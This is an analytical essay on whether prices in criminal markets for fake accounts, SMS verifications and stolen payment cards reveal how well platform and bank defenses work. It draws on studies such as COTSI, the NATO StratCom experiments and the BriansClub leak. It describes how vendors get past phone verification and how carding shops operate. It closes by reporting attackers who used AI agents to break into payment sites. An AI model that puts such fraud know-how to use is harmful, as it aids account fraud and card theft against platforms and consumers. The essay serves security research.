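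Price is also a useful warning only for defenses that make up a large part of an account's cost. Phone numbers did, so the change was easy to see when they became free. If merchants had found a way to solve every CAPTCHA for free, they would have saved about 40 cents per thousand accounts, which nobody would notice in a price of $100. A company that tracked only price could miss that its CAPTCHA and its limits on network addresses had stopped working.

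A lower price also doesn't identify the cause. SIM cards might have become cheaper in India, or merchants might have found a flaw that let them register more accounts per number or skip the phone check entirely. Each would call for a different response. Google could tell which had happened because it could look up how merchants had registered the accounts that the researchers bought. Those records led to a single carrier, and then to the services giving away its numbers. Thomas and colleagues describe such purchases as an "oracle into criminal capabilities".

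The purchased accounts also revealed weaknesses in the merchants' methods that price data could not have shown. Merchants usually lost access to a phone number within an hour, so a second code sent some days later should reach most real users but few buyers of fake accounts.

The accounts bought in April showed that merchants were already trying new internet telephone services. The price was back to normal by then, so a company that watched only the price would have thought the problem was over. This is a good reason to keep buying samples after an alarm has passed. Thomas and colleagues concluded that Google needed more precise ways to judge the reputation of phone numbers than its existing carrier-by-carrier approach.

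This kind of diagnosis requires the platform's cooperation, because outsiders can record prices and buy accounts but cannot look up the carrier, CAPTCHA attempts or network address behind each one. Most of the authors worked at Google, which gave them access to this data but also meant that the company was largely evaluating its own response.

### Phone numbers after 2014

Later research raises doubts about how long Google's fix could last. In *Characterizing the Security of the SMS Ecosystem with Public Gateways*, Reaves, Vargas and colleagues (2018) studied websites that publish every text message sent to their phone numbers, which lets anyone use the numbers for free. They collected 900,655 messages to more than 600 numbers in 31 countries over 28 months. People used the sites mainly to get around phone verification, and this changed little during the study. The researchers judged the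 countermeasures that Thomas and colleagues had proposed "largely ineffective" against this practice. Reaves, Scaife and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in *Sending out an SMS* (2016), an earlier version of the study based on 14 months of messages.

Neither version tracked the price of accounts, and free numbers can make it easy to create a few fake accounts without making them cheap in bulk. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) counted 17,141 free numbers on 29 such sites over a year. Google still limits how many accounts each number can create, according to its help page *Verify your account*. If the limit were five, as in the method merchants used in 2013, those numbers could verify about 86,000 accounts. That is less than a third of the 300,000 disabled accounts that Google gave the researchers, which were only a sample. Merchants would also have to share the numbers with everyone else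 who visits the sites.

Since then, bulk buyers have also been able to get numbers from services that sell only SMS verifications. At least one of these services ran on thousands of Android phones infected with malware, whose owners were paying for the numbers, according to *Can You Rely on OTPs?*, a report on one-time passwords by the security company Trend Micro. Because these services sell the code separately, researchers can record the price of passing a phone check instead of inferring it from the price of a finished account.

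## The Cambridge index of SMS verification prices

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) records what sellers charge for getting past the phone checks of more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues put its first version online in July 2024 and published an analysis of a year of prices in *Science* in December 2025. The Twitter and Google studies each followed one company's accounts, whereas COTSI lets researchers compare prices across platforms and countries. It is harder to tell which price differences are related to the platforms' defenses.

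### How the index works

The researchers found 17 vendors of SMS verifications and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. They wanted vendors whose prices and stock a program could collect, preferably without a login. According to the methodology of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, they selected five, but the University of Cambridge says the index uses four at a time and keeps others in reserve. By elimination, the five included one vendor the researchers suspected of using virtual numbers and one they suspected of reselling other vendors' stock.

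The index's website averages the vendors' prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock. If one vendor lists 90,000 verifications at $0.08 and another lists 10,000 at $0.40, the weighted average is about $0.11. If the first vendor then closes, the average rises to $0.40, although nobody has raised a price. A vendor may also have a large stock because its numbers rarely work and few people want them, in which case the average gives the most weight to the worst product.

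A vendor can use one SIM card to pass the checks of hundreds of platforms. Dek explained that vendors recover the cost of the card from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the many smaller ones. The price for a minor shopping site may therefore be low because other customers have already paid for the card, however good the site's own checks are. (Stock figures overlap for the same reason, since one unused number can count as available for Amazon, Tinder and Steam at once.)

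Sharing cards also makes the platforms' prices depend on each other. If WhatsApp began to reject a vendor's cards, the vendor might charge more for Telegram verifications to recover the cost of the cards. A researcher who used Telegram as the unchanged comparison would then underestimate the effect of WhatsApp's new defense.

### Differences between countries

In the year to July 2025, an SMS verification cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one. The average was $0.26 with an American number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one.

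The platforms are largely the same in every country, so their checks cannot easily explain a sixtyfold price gap. Dek and colleagues attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require buyers to show photo ID, the same mechanism as in the Google study. But platforms do not always treat countries alike. A rule like Google's limits on some Indian and Indonesian carriers would raise the price of one country's numbers without changing the cost of a SIM card there.

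Numbers can also be cheap because the vendor uses malware-infected phones instead of buying SIM cards. Trend Micro found that Indonesia and Russia were among the countries with the most phones infected by the malware behind one verification service. The phones were mostly budget models, and the company suspected that some were infected before they left the factory. Indonesian and Russian numbers were also among the cheapest in COTSI, at ten cents or less, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*. Trend Micro's data is several years older and covers only one service, so infected phones are only a possible explanation for the low prices. If the explanation is right, stricter rules for SIM buyers would do little to reduce that part of the supply.

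Expensive SIM cards protect a country only on platforms where the number's country matters. Someone who wants to influence Japanese Facebook users can register accounts with Russian or British numbers, because other users never see the number. The price that matters to that buyer is the lowest in the world, not the Japanese average. Dek and colleagues suggest that platforms label accounts with their country of origin, as X has begun to do. Labels would give buyers a reason to pay for local numbers, although many vendors also sell ways to disguise where an account comes from.

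### Differences between platforms

WhatsApp verifications cost $1.02 on average worldwide and Telegram verifications $0.89. Amazon averaged $0.12, TikTok and LinkedIn $0.11, and X and Instagram $0.10. The cheapest group, at $0.08, included the dating app Grindr, the shopping service Shopify and what Cambridge lists as "Meta". *What does a bot army cost*, an article on the Swiss news site bluewin, gives the "Meta" price as Facebook's, which makes more sense because Meta also owns Instagram and WhatsApp.

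One company therefore owns both the most expensive of these platforms and one of the cheapest. SIM costs cannot explain that difference, or the gap between platforms within a single country. In December 2025 an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Roozenbeek told Reuters that messaging apps might be more expensive because they vet new users more strictly, and called X "quite lax compared to others". WhatsApp said that it screens users with "technical and behavioral signals" as well as phone numbers.

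Demand could produce the same gap. WhatsApp and Telegram show other users the phone number behind an account, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local person needs a local number and cannot switch to the cheapest country. Messaging services were also the main target of the customers Trend Micro studied, and the company linked fake accounts on them to romance and investment scams. Prices alone cannot show how much of WhatsApp's premium comes from its vetting and how much from its accounts' value to scammers.

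A low price doesn't prove that a platform's defense is weak either, because SMS verification is only one step in creating an account. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested the whole process for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, using a program that signed up for accounts automatically with bought SMS and email verifications. Facebook suspended the accounts immediately, while on YouTube and TikTok the program could finish registering without solving a CAPTCHA. Yet Facebook is in COTSI's cheapest group, and YouTube had the highest minimum price for an SMS verification among the six platforms they compared. Ranking Facebook and YouTube by the price of SMS verification would therefore have put them in the wrong order for resistance to automated sign-ups.

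### Verifications that fail

Dek and colleagues also bought verifications for American Facebook accounts, which worked 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. They attribute much of the difference to the type of number. Virtual numbers come from companies that sell phone services to businesses, and they are cheap and easy to buy by the thousand. But they often carry data that identifies the company, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier is much harder to tell from a real customer's.

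With invented prices, the difference is easy to see:

| | Cheaper listing | More expensive listing |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Share that work | 21% | 90% |
| Price per working verification | $1.19 | $0.56 |

The seller with the better phone numbers would remain the better buy at any price up to $1.07. Failed attempts may also add costs, because some platforms block the network address of anyone whose registration fails. If each failure used up an address worth $0.05, the real costs would be $1.38 and $0.56.

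COTSI does not record success rates. If Facebook found a way to reject nearly all virtual numbers, vendors might keep advertising them at the old price, as the Twitter merchants did with suspended accounts, and the index would not change. If vendors withdrew the numbers instead, the average price would rise because only the more expensive physical numbers remained. The index would then reflect the improvement, but the size of the increase would depend on how much stock each vendor had listed. A small monthly sample of test purchases on each major platform would remove much of this uncertainty.

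### Prices before elections

Elections provide the clearest evidence that prices can move without any change in a defense. Dek and colleagues examined prices for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between the summers of 2024 and 2025. Prices for verifications with phone numbers from the country about to vote rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

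They attribute the increases to demand from influence operations, which need local numbers on apps that display them but can use Facebook accounts registered in any country. The difference between the platforms supports the claim that demand rose. If SIM cards had become scarce before elections, prices should have risen for Facebook too. Tighter checks by WhatsApp and Telegram before each country's election could also have raised prices, but it would be odd for two rival companies to tighten them at the same times and with similar effects.

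The buyers' identities are less clear. Political party campaigners and scammers taking advantage of the news would also want local numbers. Dek notes that governments often use their own infrastructure, although he suspects they outsource some of the work.

A modest improvement in a platform's defenses would cause price increases of about this size. If half of all attempts to register an account succeed, cutting that share to 43.5% raises the cost of each account by 15%. Someone who followed WhatsApp's price in one country and did not know about the election could easily mistake the increase for an improvement in the company's defenses. A 15% increase on WhatsApp's global average price is about 15 cents per account, or $150 for a thousand accounts, which is trivial for buyers.

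### New laws, a police raid and a closed vendor

The *Science* analysis stops in July 2025, just before several events that should have affected the market. There seem to be no published estimates of their effect on prices, but some of their effects on supply are known.

Russia had the cheapest numbers of the five countries above until a law that took effect on September 1, 2025 banned people from handing their phone numbers or one-time codes to others. Meduza's *With scams flourishing in wartime Russia, lawmakers crack down* reports fines of 30,000 to 50,000 rubles ($380–630), and up to three years in prison for organizers. Vendors then stopped offering Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge, but even vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. This change would appear in COTSI only as a gap, caused by the law rather than by the platforms' defenses.

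In the first criminal case under the law, the payment was 9,000 rubles ($111) for each phone contract signed, according to *Russia Opens First Criminal Case Under New SIM Card Transfer Law* (The Moscow Times, 2025). At the old average of 8 cents, a vendor would have had to sell almost 1,400 verifications from one card to earn that back. The police did not say what the cards were for. The price of Russian numbers may have risen enormously, but more likely the buyers wanted the cards for something more profitable than verifications.

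Even a complete record of Russian prices would be hard to interpret, because other measures were introduced at almost the same time. Also from September 1, Russians could block anyone from registering a SIM card remotely in their name. An official quoted by www1.ru (2026) said this had made illicit SIM cards much harder to get. Then, at the end of October, the authorities reportedly told mobile operators to block the codes that new users need to join Telegram and WhatsApp. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025) describes a test with two numbers, one of which still worked.

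Britain's ban on SIM farms, devices that run many SIM cards at once, would be easier to study. The university describes it as law from April 2025, but the government had only announced it by then. The ban is part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, and was due to take effect six months later. It makes it a crime to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason, punishable by an unlimited fine in England and Wales. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) is guidance for the police and the public on which uses are legitimate.

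If the ban works, British numbers should become scarcer and more expensive on every platform, while numbers from similar countries should not. The effect may be smaller because some of the cheap British supply may consist of virtual numbers, which need no SIM farm, and because the law is hard to enforce against farms abroad. British numbers are also so cheap that even tripling their price, to $0.30, would make them only slightly more expensive than American ones.

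Days after the ban was due to begin, Baldock (2026) reported in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* that one of Britain's largest mobile operators had started helping the National Crime Agency locate the farms. So a rise in British prices this winter could come from the ban, the operator's help, or both.

On October 10, 2025, police in Austria, Estonia and Latvia raided a network that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. They arrested seven people, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025), and seized 1,200 SIM devices and 40,000 active SIM cards. ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims* reports that customers had used the service to create almost 50 million fake accounts. Like Twitter's mass suspension, such a raid destroys stock without raising the cost of replacing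 it. Prices should therefore rise only briefly, if at all, unless the arrests scare other vendors out of the business.

One of the four vendors that supplied COTSI's data disappeared in December 2025. A rival seller claims in a blog post, *The SMS-Activate Shutdown*, that the vendor had over 200,000 monthly users and kept their unspent balances. The rival has an interest in telling the story this way, but the closure affects the index regardless, because when a large vendor leaves, the average moves toward the prices of those that remain, then moves again when a reserve vendor replaces it. A comparison between 2025 and 2026 should therefore use only vendors present in both years.

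### Buying fake engagement and checking how much survives

The NATO centre measured how long purchased engagement and the fake accounts behind it stay online, which COTSI does not. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 non-political posts from their own fake accounts on seven platforms. They paid ten providers a total of €252 for likes, comments, shares, views and followers, which about 30,000 fake accounts delivered. They checked how much of the engagement was still online after four weeks, and how many of the accounts were after five weeks. They also recorded the prices of fake accounts on three markets.

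| Platform | Price of a fake account | Fake accounts removed | Engagement still online, 2024 | Engagement still online, 2025 | Price of engagement since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | 99% | 70% | Fell |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | 93% | 79% | Fell |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | 100% | 68% or 83% | Fell |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | 79% | 56% | Rose slightly |
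| X | €0.013 | 82% | 62% | 43% | Rose |
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | 99% | 84% | Rose slightly |

(The study gives both figures for TikTok in 2025.)

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret higher prices for accounts and SMS verifications as a sign that platforms are working harder to keep fakes out. VKontakte, a Russian social network, fits this interpretation because it had by far the most expensive accounts and the highest removal rate. X is an exception, since it removed 82% of the fakes but had the second-cheapest accounts. Dividing the price by the share of fakes that survived raises the cost of an X account from 1.3 to about 7 cents, close to TikTok's. This correction is rough because the accounts that delivered the engagement may differ from those on sale.

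Prices for fake engagement are even less informative. All six platforms tested in both years removed more of it in 2025 than in 2024, but the price rose on three and fell on three. On Facebook, the share that survived fell from 93% to 79%, so the listed price would have had to drop by 15% to keep the cost of lasting engagement the same. TikTok told the researchers that broader market forces and changes in attackers' methods drive manipulation trends. TikTok had an interest in saying this because its prices had fallen, but the results for the other platforms support it.

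VKontakte also shows how much the conclusion depends on which price is used. Its fake accounts rose in price more than those of any other platform, while its SMS verifications and engagement became cheaper. A speculative explanation for the split between account and verification prices is that vendors may now have only foreign numbers to offer, which VKontakte distrusts, so verifications are cheap because they seldom lead to a usable account. Account removals can also mislead as a measure of defense, because VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place.

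A finished Instagram account cost less than one cent, a small fraction of COTSI's average price for an Instagram verification, so that average is not a lower limit on what a fake account costs. Merchants may have used each number several times, as they did for Google accounts, or bought verifications in the cheapest country, where those for the large platforms cost a few cents at most. Some may have avoided the phone check.

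The two projects are only partly independent. Trementum, a research company, carried out the NATO centre's experiment and helped develop COTSI, and the centre took its SMS prices from the index. The experiment's purchases are still separate evidence, and the centre has made similar ones since 2019.

In one of the early rounds, €300 bought about 54,000 likes, comments, views and followers, and four-fifths were still online after four weeks, according to NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*. In 2025, €252 bought about 99,000 items. X had the lowest survival rate of the seven platforms, at 43%. Even if that rate had applied to all seven, each euro would have bought about 170 lasting items, compared with 145 in the earlier round. The mix of products and platforms changed between the two rounds, so the comparison is loose, but falling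 prices appear to have more than offset better removal.

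## Stolen payment cards in carding shops

A stolen payment card should cost less when banks get better at stopping fraud, because the card is worth only what a buyer can spend before the bank blocks it. This is the opposite of fake accounts, which cost more when a platform's defenses improve.

### What the shops sell

Carding shops look much like ordinary web shops, with search boxes, shopping carts and customer support. Most of their stock is magnetic stripe data, which lets a buyer make a physical copy of a card and use it in a store. The stripe does not contain the security code printed on the card, so this data is mainly useful in stores. Thieves collect it with malware on shop terminals or with devices hidden in cash machines and gas pumps. The shops also sell the details that people type into websites, such as the card number and the printed code. These details work only for online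 purchases.

Before paying, a buyer can usually see which bank issued the card, its brand and type, the country and the expiry date. Bulakh and Gupta (2015), in *Characterizing Credit Card Black Markets on the Web*, collected such listings from three shops between July 2014 and February 2015. They analyzed 133,592 cards and found large differences in average advertised price:

| Type of card | Average advertised price |
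|---|---|
| Credit | $12.17 |
| Debit | $9.52 |
| Business | $18.14 |
| Prepaid | $7.59 |
| Issued in the United States | $10.25 |
| Issued in Australia | $23.76 |

These averages combine shops that sold different things. An Australian card cost $46 at a shop that sold only stripe data and $13 at one that sold mostly online card details. At the second shop, debit cards cost slightly more than credit cards, the reverse of the overall pattern.

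A card's price also depends on how recently it was stolen and what data comes with it. In 2006, recently stolen cards that came with the security code and the owner's full details sold at a premium on the chat channels where criminals traded cards, according to *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007).

### What a buyer can afford to pay

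The most that a buyer can sensibly pay for a stolen card is:

maximum price = (chance the card is valid × chance the charge passes × value obtained) − cost of cashing out

Cashing out means turning the card into money, for example by buying goods and reselling them. (Some buyers want the purchase itself, such as an account with an AI company.)

Suppose a card has an 80% chance of still being active and a charge has a 30% chance of passing the bank's fraud checks. A successful charge brings in $200, and the buyer spends $20 on cashing out whether or not it succeeds. The card is worth at most 0.8 × 0.3 × $200 − $20 = $28 to the buyer. If the bank halves the pass rate to 15%, expected fraud also halves, but the maximum price falls by 86%, to $4, because cashing out still costs $20. At a pass rate of 12.5%, the card is worthless to the buyer.

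The actual price is usually below this maximum, because sellers compete. How far below depends on how many cards thieves have to sell, so defenses against theft and defenses against fraud move the price in opposite directions:

| Change | Effect on the market | Price of a stolen card |
|---|---|---|
| Stores protect card data better | Fewer cards for sale | Rises |
| Banks detect fraud better | Each card is worth less | Falls |
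| Thieves break into a large retailer | More cards for sale | Falls |
| Cashing out becomes cheaper | Each card is worth more | Rises |

A falling price could therefore mean that banks have become better at detecting fraud or that a retailer has just lost a million card numbers. The number of cards sold helps to show which. Buyers get more cards after a large theft but should buy fewer if fraud detection improves, even though the price falls in both cases. Outsiders can rarely count sales, but one shop's records did become public.

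### Inside BriansClub

In *Swiped*, Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues (2021) analyzed the leaked database of a large carding shop, covering January 2015 to January 2019. They did not name the shop, to avoid publicizing it, but an article on the study from their university, NYU, identifies it as Brian's Club (*Chips vs. Strip*, 2020). KrebsOnSecurity (2020), which had received the leaked data, confirms that it reached one of the study's authors. The researchers had good reason to think the records were genuine, because test purchases made on behalf of banks appeared in the database and 96% of the shop's Bitcoin addresses were on the public transaction ledger.

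BriansClub got its stolen cards from 121 suppliers, who received between 45% and 90% of the price of each card sold. It had about 68,000 buyers. Its two administrators apparently set the prices. They tested 20 cards from each new batch and advertised the share that worked. After buying a card, a customer could pay $0.50 to have it checked and usually got a refund if the bank declined the test charge. The shop promised to sell each card only once.

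| | Magnetic stripe data | Online card details |
|---|---|---|
| Cards listed | 19 million | 448,000 |
| Share sold | 40% | 83% |
| Range of prices paid | $0.21–256.76 | $0.93–48.50 |
| Median price paid | $13.91 | $12.61 |
| Revenue before refunds | $99.1 million | $4.8 million |
| Average commission per batch | 55% | 81% |

The two products had similar median prices, but magnetic stripe data was so plentiful that most of it never sold. Online card details were scarce, and their suppliers could demand a much larger share of the price.

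Refunds bring the listed price closer to the effective price. Suppose a batch costs $10 per card and 75% of the cards are active. A buyer pays $13.33 for each active card without refunds, but $10 plus about $0.67 for checks with them. However, 46% of the stripe data and 55% of the online details that customers bought were not refundable. Even after a check confirms that a card is active, the bank may reject a large purchase an hour later, and the buyer bears that risk.

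If a bank cancels a stolen card before the shop sells it, the shop refunds the buyer and the supplier earns nothing. Some of the bank's success will therefore appear in the refund rate rather than the price. Refunds rose from 27% of BriansClub's revenue in 2015 to 32% in 2018, but the shop changed its refund rules so often that Aliapoulios and colleagues would not treat the increase as evidence about the banks.

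### What buyers paid more for

The share of cards in a batch that the shop advertised as valid was the best predictor of the price of magnetic stripe data. The average starting price was $56.75 for batches above 95% and $24.23 for batches below 40%.

Age affected the price almost as much. The median price of stripe data was $18.48 for new stock and $2.91 for cards that had been on sale for 20 weeks or more. Banks look for a store that many defrauded customers have visited, then flag other cards used there. How fast the price falls might therefore indicate how quickly banks trace a theft, though it would overstate their speed because many buyers have already passed over a card that is still unsold after 20 weeks. Online card details kept their price much better. According to the shop's operators, such cards often have no store in common for the banks to find.

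Buyers also had strong preferences among American banks and types of card. These are the figures for stripe data:

| Issuer or type | Median price paid | Share sold |
|---|---|---|
| USAA Savings Bank | $22.17 | 83% |
| Capital One | $21.42 | 42% |
| Chase | $3.00 | 27% |
| American Express | $2.91 | 27% |
| 6,815 small issuers | $14.45 | 55% |
| Credit cards | $15.28 | 39% |
| Prepaid debit cards | $14.45 | 68% |
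| Other debit cards | $10.20 | 40% |

Aliapoulios and colleagues infer that buyers expected weaker fraud checks at some banks than at others. The low price of American Express cards fits this explanation, since they were also among the cheapest in Bulakh and Gupta's listings. Prepaid cards sold well but for slightly less than credit cards, perhaps because buyers expected charges to go through but balances to be small. In the formula, doubling a card's pass rate and halving its balance leaves its value unchanged.

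But these prices measure what criminals believed about the banks, and those beliefs may have been wrong. Buyers spent far more per inhabitant on cards stolen in South Carolina than on those from any other state, and the researchers could not tell whether the region's defenses were weaker or criminals only believed they were. The database does not record what happened when buyers tried to use the cards.

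### The switch to chip cards

The best test of the model comes from a change in American payment rules. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, but in 2015 many stores still swiped chip cards. From October 1 of that year, a store that swiped a chip card had to cover the loss if the card was counterfeit. This gave stores a reason to insist on the chip, which can't be reproduced from a copied stripe. Stolen stripe data should therefore have lost value if it came from a chip card, but not if it came from a card without a chip.

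That is broadly what happened at BriansClub. Around the time of the change, buyers paid a median of $20.37 for stripe data from a chip card and $14.45 for data from a chipless card. In early 2016 the price for chip cards fell sharply to $9.76, and it stayed below the price for chipless cards for the rest of the period. Buyers took 84% of the chipless cards and 35% of the chip cards that suppliers added after the change.

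The comparison with chipless cards makes this stronger evidence than the recovery of Google's account prices, which had no similar comparison. The same customers could choose between both kinds of card in one shop, so a general fall in demand cannot explain why they came to prefer one kind. Dead cards don't explain it either, since customers got refunds for 24% of the chip cards they bought and 30% of the chipless ones. In terms of the formula, the chance that a charge would pass had probably fallen, while the chance that a card was valid had hardly changed.

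Part of the fall probably had other causes. The supply of chip cards grew quickly as banks issued more of them, and buyers bought more at the lower price, which is consistent with a glut. The early chip cards may also have been worth more than the later ones, if banks gave chips to their best customers first. But card type does not easily explain the lower price of chip cards. Credit cards normally sell for more, and they made up over half of the chip cards added after the change, compared with 23% of the others.

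By contrast, the median price of online card details rose from $5.46 in late 2015, when the shop began selling them, to $14.55 in 2018. The price probably rose because buyers wanted online details once copied cards became harder to use, and suppliers could not steal enough of them. Nothing in the rise suggests that banks had become worse at stopping online fraud. Aliapoulios and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve estimate that fraud with physical cards fell by 21% after the United States adopted chips, while fraud without the card present rose by 34%.

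BriansClub grew despite the introduction of chip cards. Its suppliers added 38,800 cards a week in 2015 and 93,600 in 2018. Thieves could still copy data from the magnetic stripe because many stores swiped chip cards instead of reading the chip. In 2018, American customers still made 43% of in-person payments with the stripe. The shop's profit before staff and other running costs rose from $5.6 million in 2016 to $9.1 million in 2018.

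Suppliers' earnings may be a better guide to the difficulty of theft than the prices buyers pay. The suppliers' share of revenue after refunds fell from 79% in 2015 to about 60% in 2018. Combined with the median price of stripe data, this suggests that a thief earned roughly $12 per card in 2015 and $8 in 2018. We would expect both the price and the suppliers' share to fall if stripe data had become easier to steal, although the shop may instead have become better at bargaining.

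### Advertised prices and actual sales

An outsider who estimated BriansClub's income from its listings would have arrived at a figure several times too high. If all 19.4 million cards had sold at the average price that buyers paid, the shop would have taken in about $258 million. It actually took in $104 million and refunded $34 million of that.

Discounts, which reduced the price of stripe data by 25% on average, were also hard to see from outside. A program could have recorded the public discounts on older stock, but the shop gave loyal customers further discounts on 75% of stripe purchases. After discounts and refunds, the shop earned only about $50 for every $100 of stripe data sold, measured at list price.

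These figures cast doubt on revenue estimates based on listings. Bulakh and Gupta estimated that two shops earned $181,000 and $277,000 a month by multiplying the number of cards sold by the average advertised price. Because they bought nothing and had no access to the shops' records, they presumably counted a card as sold when its listing disappeared. On that basis, one of the shops sold 97% of its stock, compared with 40% at BriansClub. Some of the missing cards had probably expired or been withdrawn by the shop.

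Bulakh and Gupta also noticed that almost 70% of the cards cost $10 or less, about what a bank spends on replacing one. They suggested that banks could save money by buying back their own cards, though they didn't recommend it. Buybacks would reward thieves, and the added demand would raise prices. Anyone tracking those prices might then wrongly conclude that stores had become better at protecting card data.

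### Very cheap cards on open chat channels

Before carding shops, many criminals traded on Internet Relay Chat, a system of public chat channels. Franklin and colleagues recorded 13 million messages from such channels between January and August 2006. *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2007) points out that they did not explain how they chose the channels.

The messages contained 100,490 different card numbers. Of these, 87,143 passed the Luhn check, a calculation on the digits that detects typing errors but cannot show whether a bank has issued the number. Franklin and colleagues multiplied that count by $427.50, the median loss reported by victims of card fraud, and estimated that the cards were worth $37 million to criminals. They acknowledged that this estimate was probably too high for the cards they saw, since it assumed that all were active.

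The study also proposed using the market to measure security. Franklin and colleagues defined the "cost to buy" as what an attacker would pay for enough resources to overcome a defense. Their example was hacked computers, the only good for which they published a series of prices. If a defense could withstand 1,000 attacking machines, buying enough to overcome it cost $100,000 in January 2006 and as little as $20,000 in February. Franklin and colleagues warned that they had not yet shown the cost to buy to be a reliable measure of risk. The figures were asking prices, and the data did not include the private messages in which buyers and sellers agreed on terms.

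*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) argued that such prices could not be taken at face value. Sellers offered cards for as little as 50 cents when the accounts supposedly held thousands of dollars. A seller with real cards should have been able to find someone to cash them out for less than 99% of the money. Herley and Florêncio concluded that many of the sellers were "rippers", criminals who took payment and delivered nothing, or sold the same card to several people.

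The argument rests on the economist George Akerlof's theory of the "market for lemons", named after the American term for a bad used car. Suppose that the values sellers place on their goods are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and that each good is worth one and a half times as much to buyers, who can't judge its quality before they buy. At a price of $0.60, only sellers who value their goods at $0.60 or less will sell. The average value to those sellers is $0.30, so buyers will pay at most $0.45. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though buyers would value every good more than its seller does.

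The chat channels came close to these conditions. Buyers could not inspect a card without learning its number, could not get a refund, and could not punish a cheat who returned under a new name. Even the channels' own checking services were fraudulent. Franklin and colleagues examined the software behind a command that supposedly looked up a card's credit limit and found that it returned made-up limits. Criminals submitted 25,696 different card numbers to the command, and the researchers suspected that the administrators used it to steal those cards.

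Herley and Florêncio illustrated the effect on prices with an example. Suppose that a stolen card could bring in $350 and that banks stop 90% of the fraud, so a real card is worth $35 on average. Cards sell for $3.50, and buyers want to double their money, which means getting $7 back per card. If q is the share of sellers who cheat:

$35 × (1 − q) = $7, so q = 0.8

At these prices, four out of five cards for sale would be worthless. Of the $3,500 buyers spend on 1,000 cards, $2,800 would go to cheats and $700 to sellers with real cards.

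The example assumes that banks stop 90% of the fraud. If they stopped 98% and nobody cheated, a card would also bring in $7 on average and buyers would pay the same $3.50. A very low price may therefore mean that most sellers are dishonest, that banks are very effective or that stolen cards are abundant. Herley and Florêncio showed that abundance was not the only explanation, but the price alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

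Herley and Florêncio also thought that successful criminals would avoid open channels and deal with partners they trusted. The prices researchers could see would then come mostly from beginners and people who had no better use for the cards. None of the studies Herley and Florêncio reviewed had recorded a completed sale.

### How far refunds answer the objection

Unlike the chat channels, BriansClub tested samples, gave refunds and had a reputation to protect. Its records include 7.8 million cards sold, and returning customers accounted for 99% of spending on stripe data. Customers who had been cheated probably wouldn't have kept coming back. The largest supplier earned almost $17 million, which is evidence against the idea that only unsuccessful criminals sell to strangers.

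Buyers still faced some uncertainty, because the shop controlled the checking service and a supplier could have sold the same card elsewhere. By January 2019 the shop accepted no returns on newly added online card details. Prices for these details had been rising as refunds became rarer, although according to the theory the lack of refunds should have driven buyers away. Buyers apparently trusted the shop enough to take the risk, or had few alternatives.

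Herley and Florêncio's argument therefore applies to markets where buyers have no protection and to shops that nobody has tested, but much less to an established shop with refunds. BriansClub survived for years, so it was probably more reliable than most shops, and the scam shops that Thomas and colleagues warned about in their 2015 survey may look identical from outside.

The warning about listings has also held up well. The security company Symantec added up the asking prices of all the cards it saw advertised and got $163 million. It then valued the same cards at $5.3 billion by assuming that criminals would obtain $350 from each. Herley and Florêncio replied that if a quarter of the cards sold and buyers doubled their money, the fraud would total $82 million, and they doubted that even a quarter would sell. At BriansClub 40% of the cards sold, but that share would raise their estimate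 only to about $130 million, a small fraction of Symantec's.

### Newer figures

There seem to be no reliable prices for stolen cards in 2025 or 2026, because no shop's sales records from those years have become public. Such leaks are rare, according to *What goes around comes around*, a report by the security company Group-IB on a shop whose data leaked in 2021. The shop had 623,036 payment records, up from 485,617 in an earlier leak in January 2020. This 28% increase does not justify Group-IB's assumption that the owners' profits had "grown exponentially", especially if many of the cards never sold.

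Surveys by security companies usually have to rely on advertised prices. Symantec's 2008 survey gave a range of $0.10 to $25 for a credit card, so wide that typical prices could have doubled without changing it. A company that samples a few shops also cannot see loyalty discounts, and it may count the same unsold cards month after month. To be useful as a measure of defense, a survey would need to track the same shops and card types over time and report how many cards sold.

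More is known about the recent cost of stealing cards. In September 2026, *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reported on attacks, discovered by the security company Gambit, in which the attackers used AI models to break into websites. In November, another attacker paid about $3 in AI fees for each attempt to find weaknesses in 26 payment and affiliate companies. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 400,250 of the stolen cards had not expired and that 184,965 came with their security codes.

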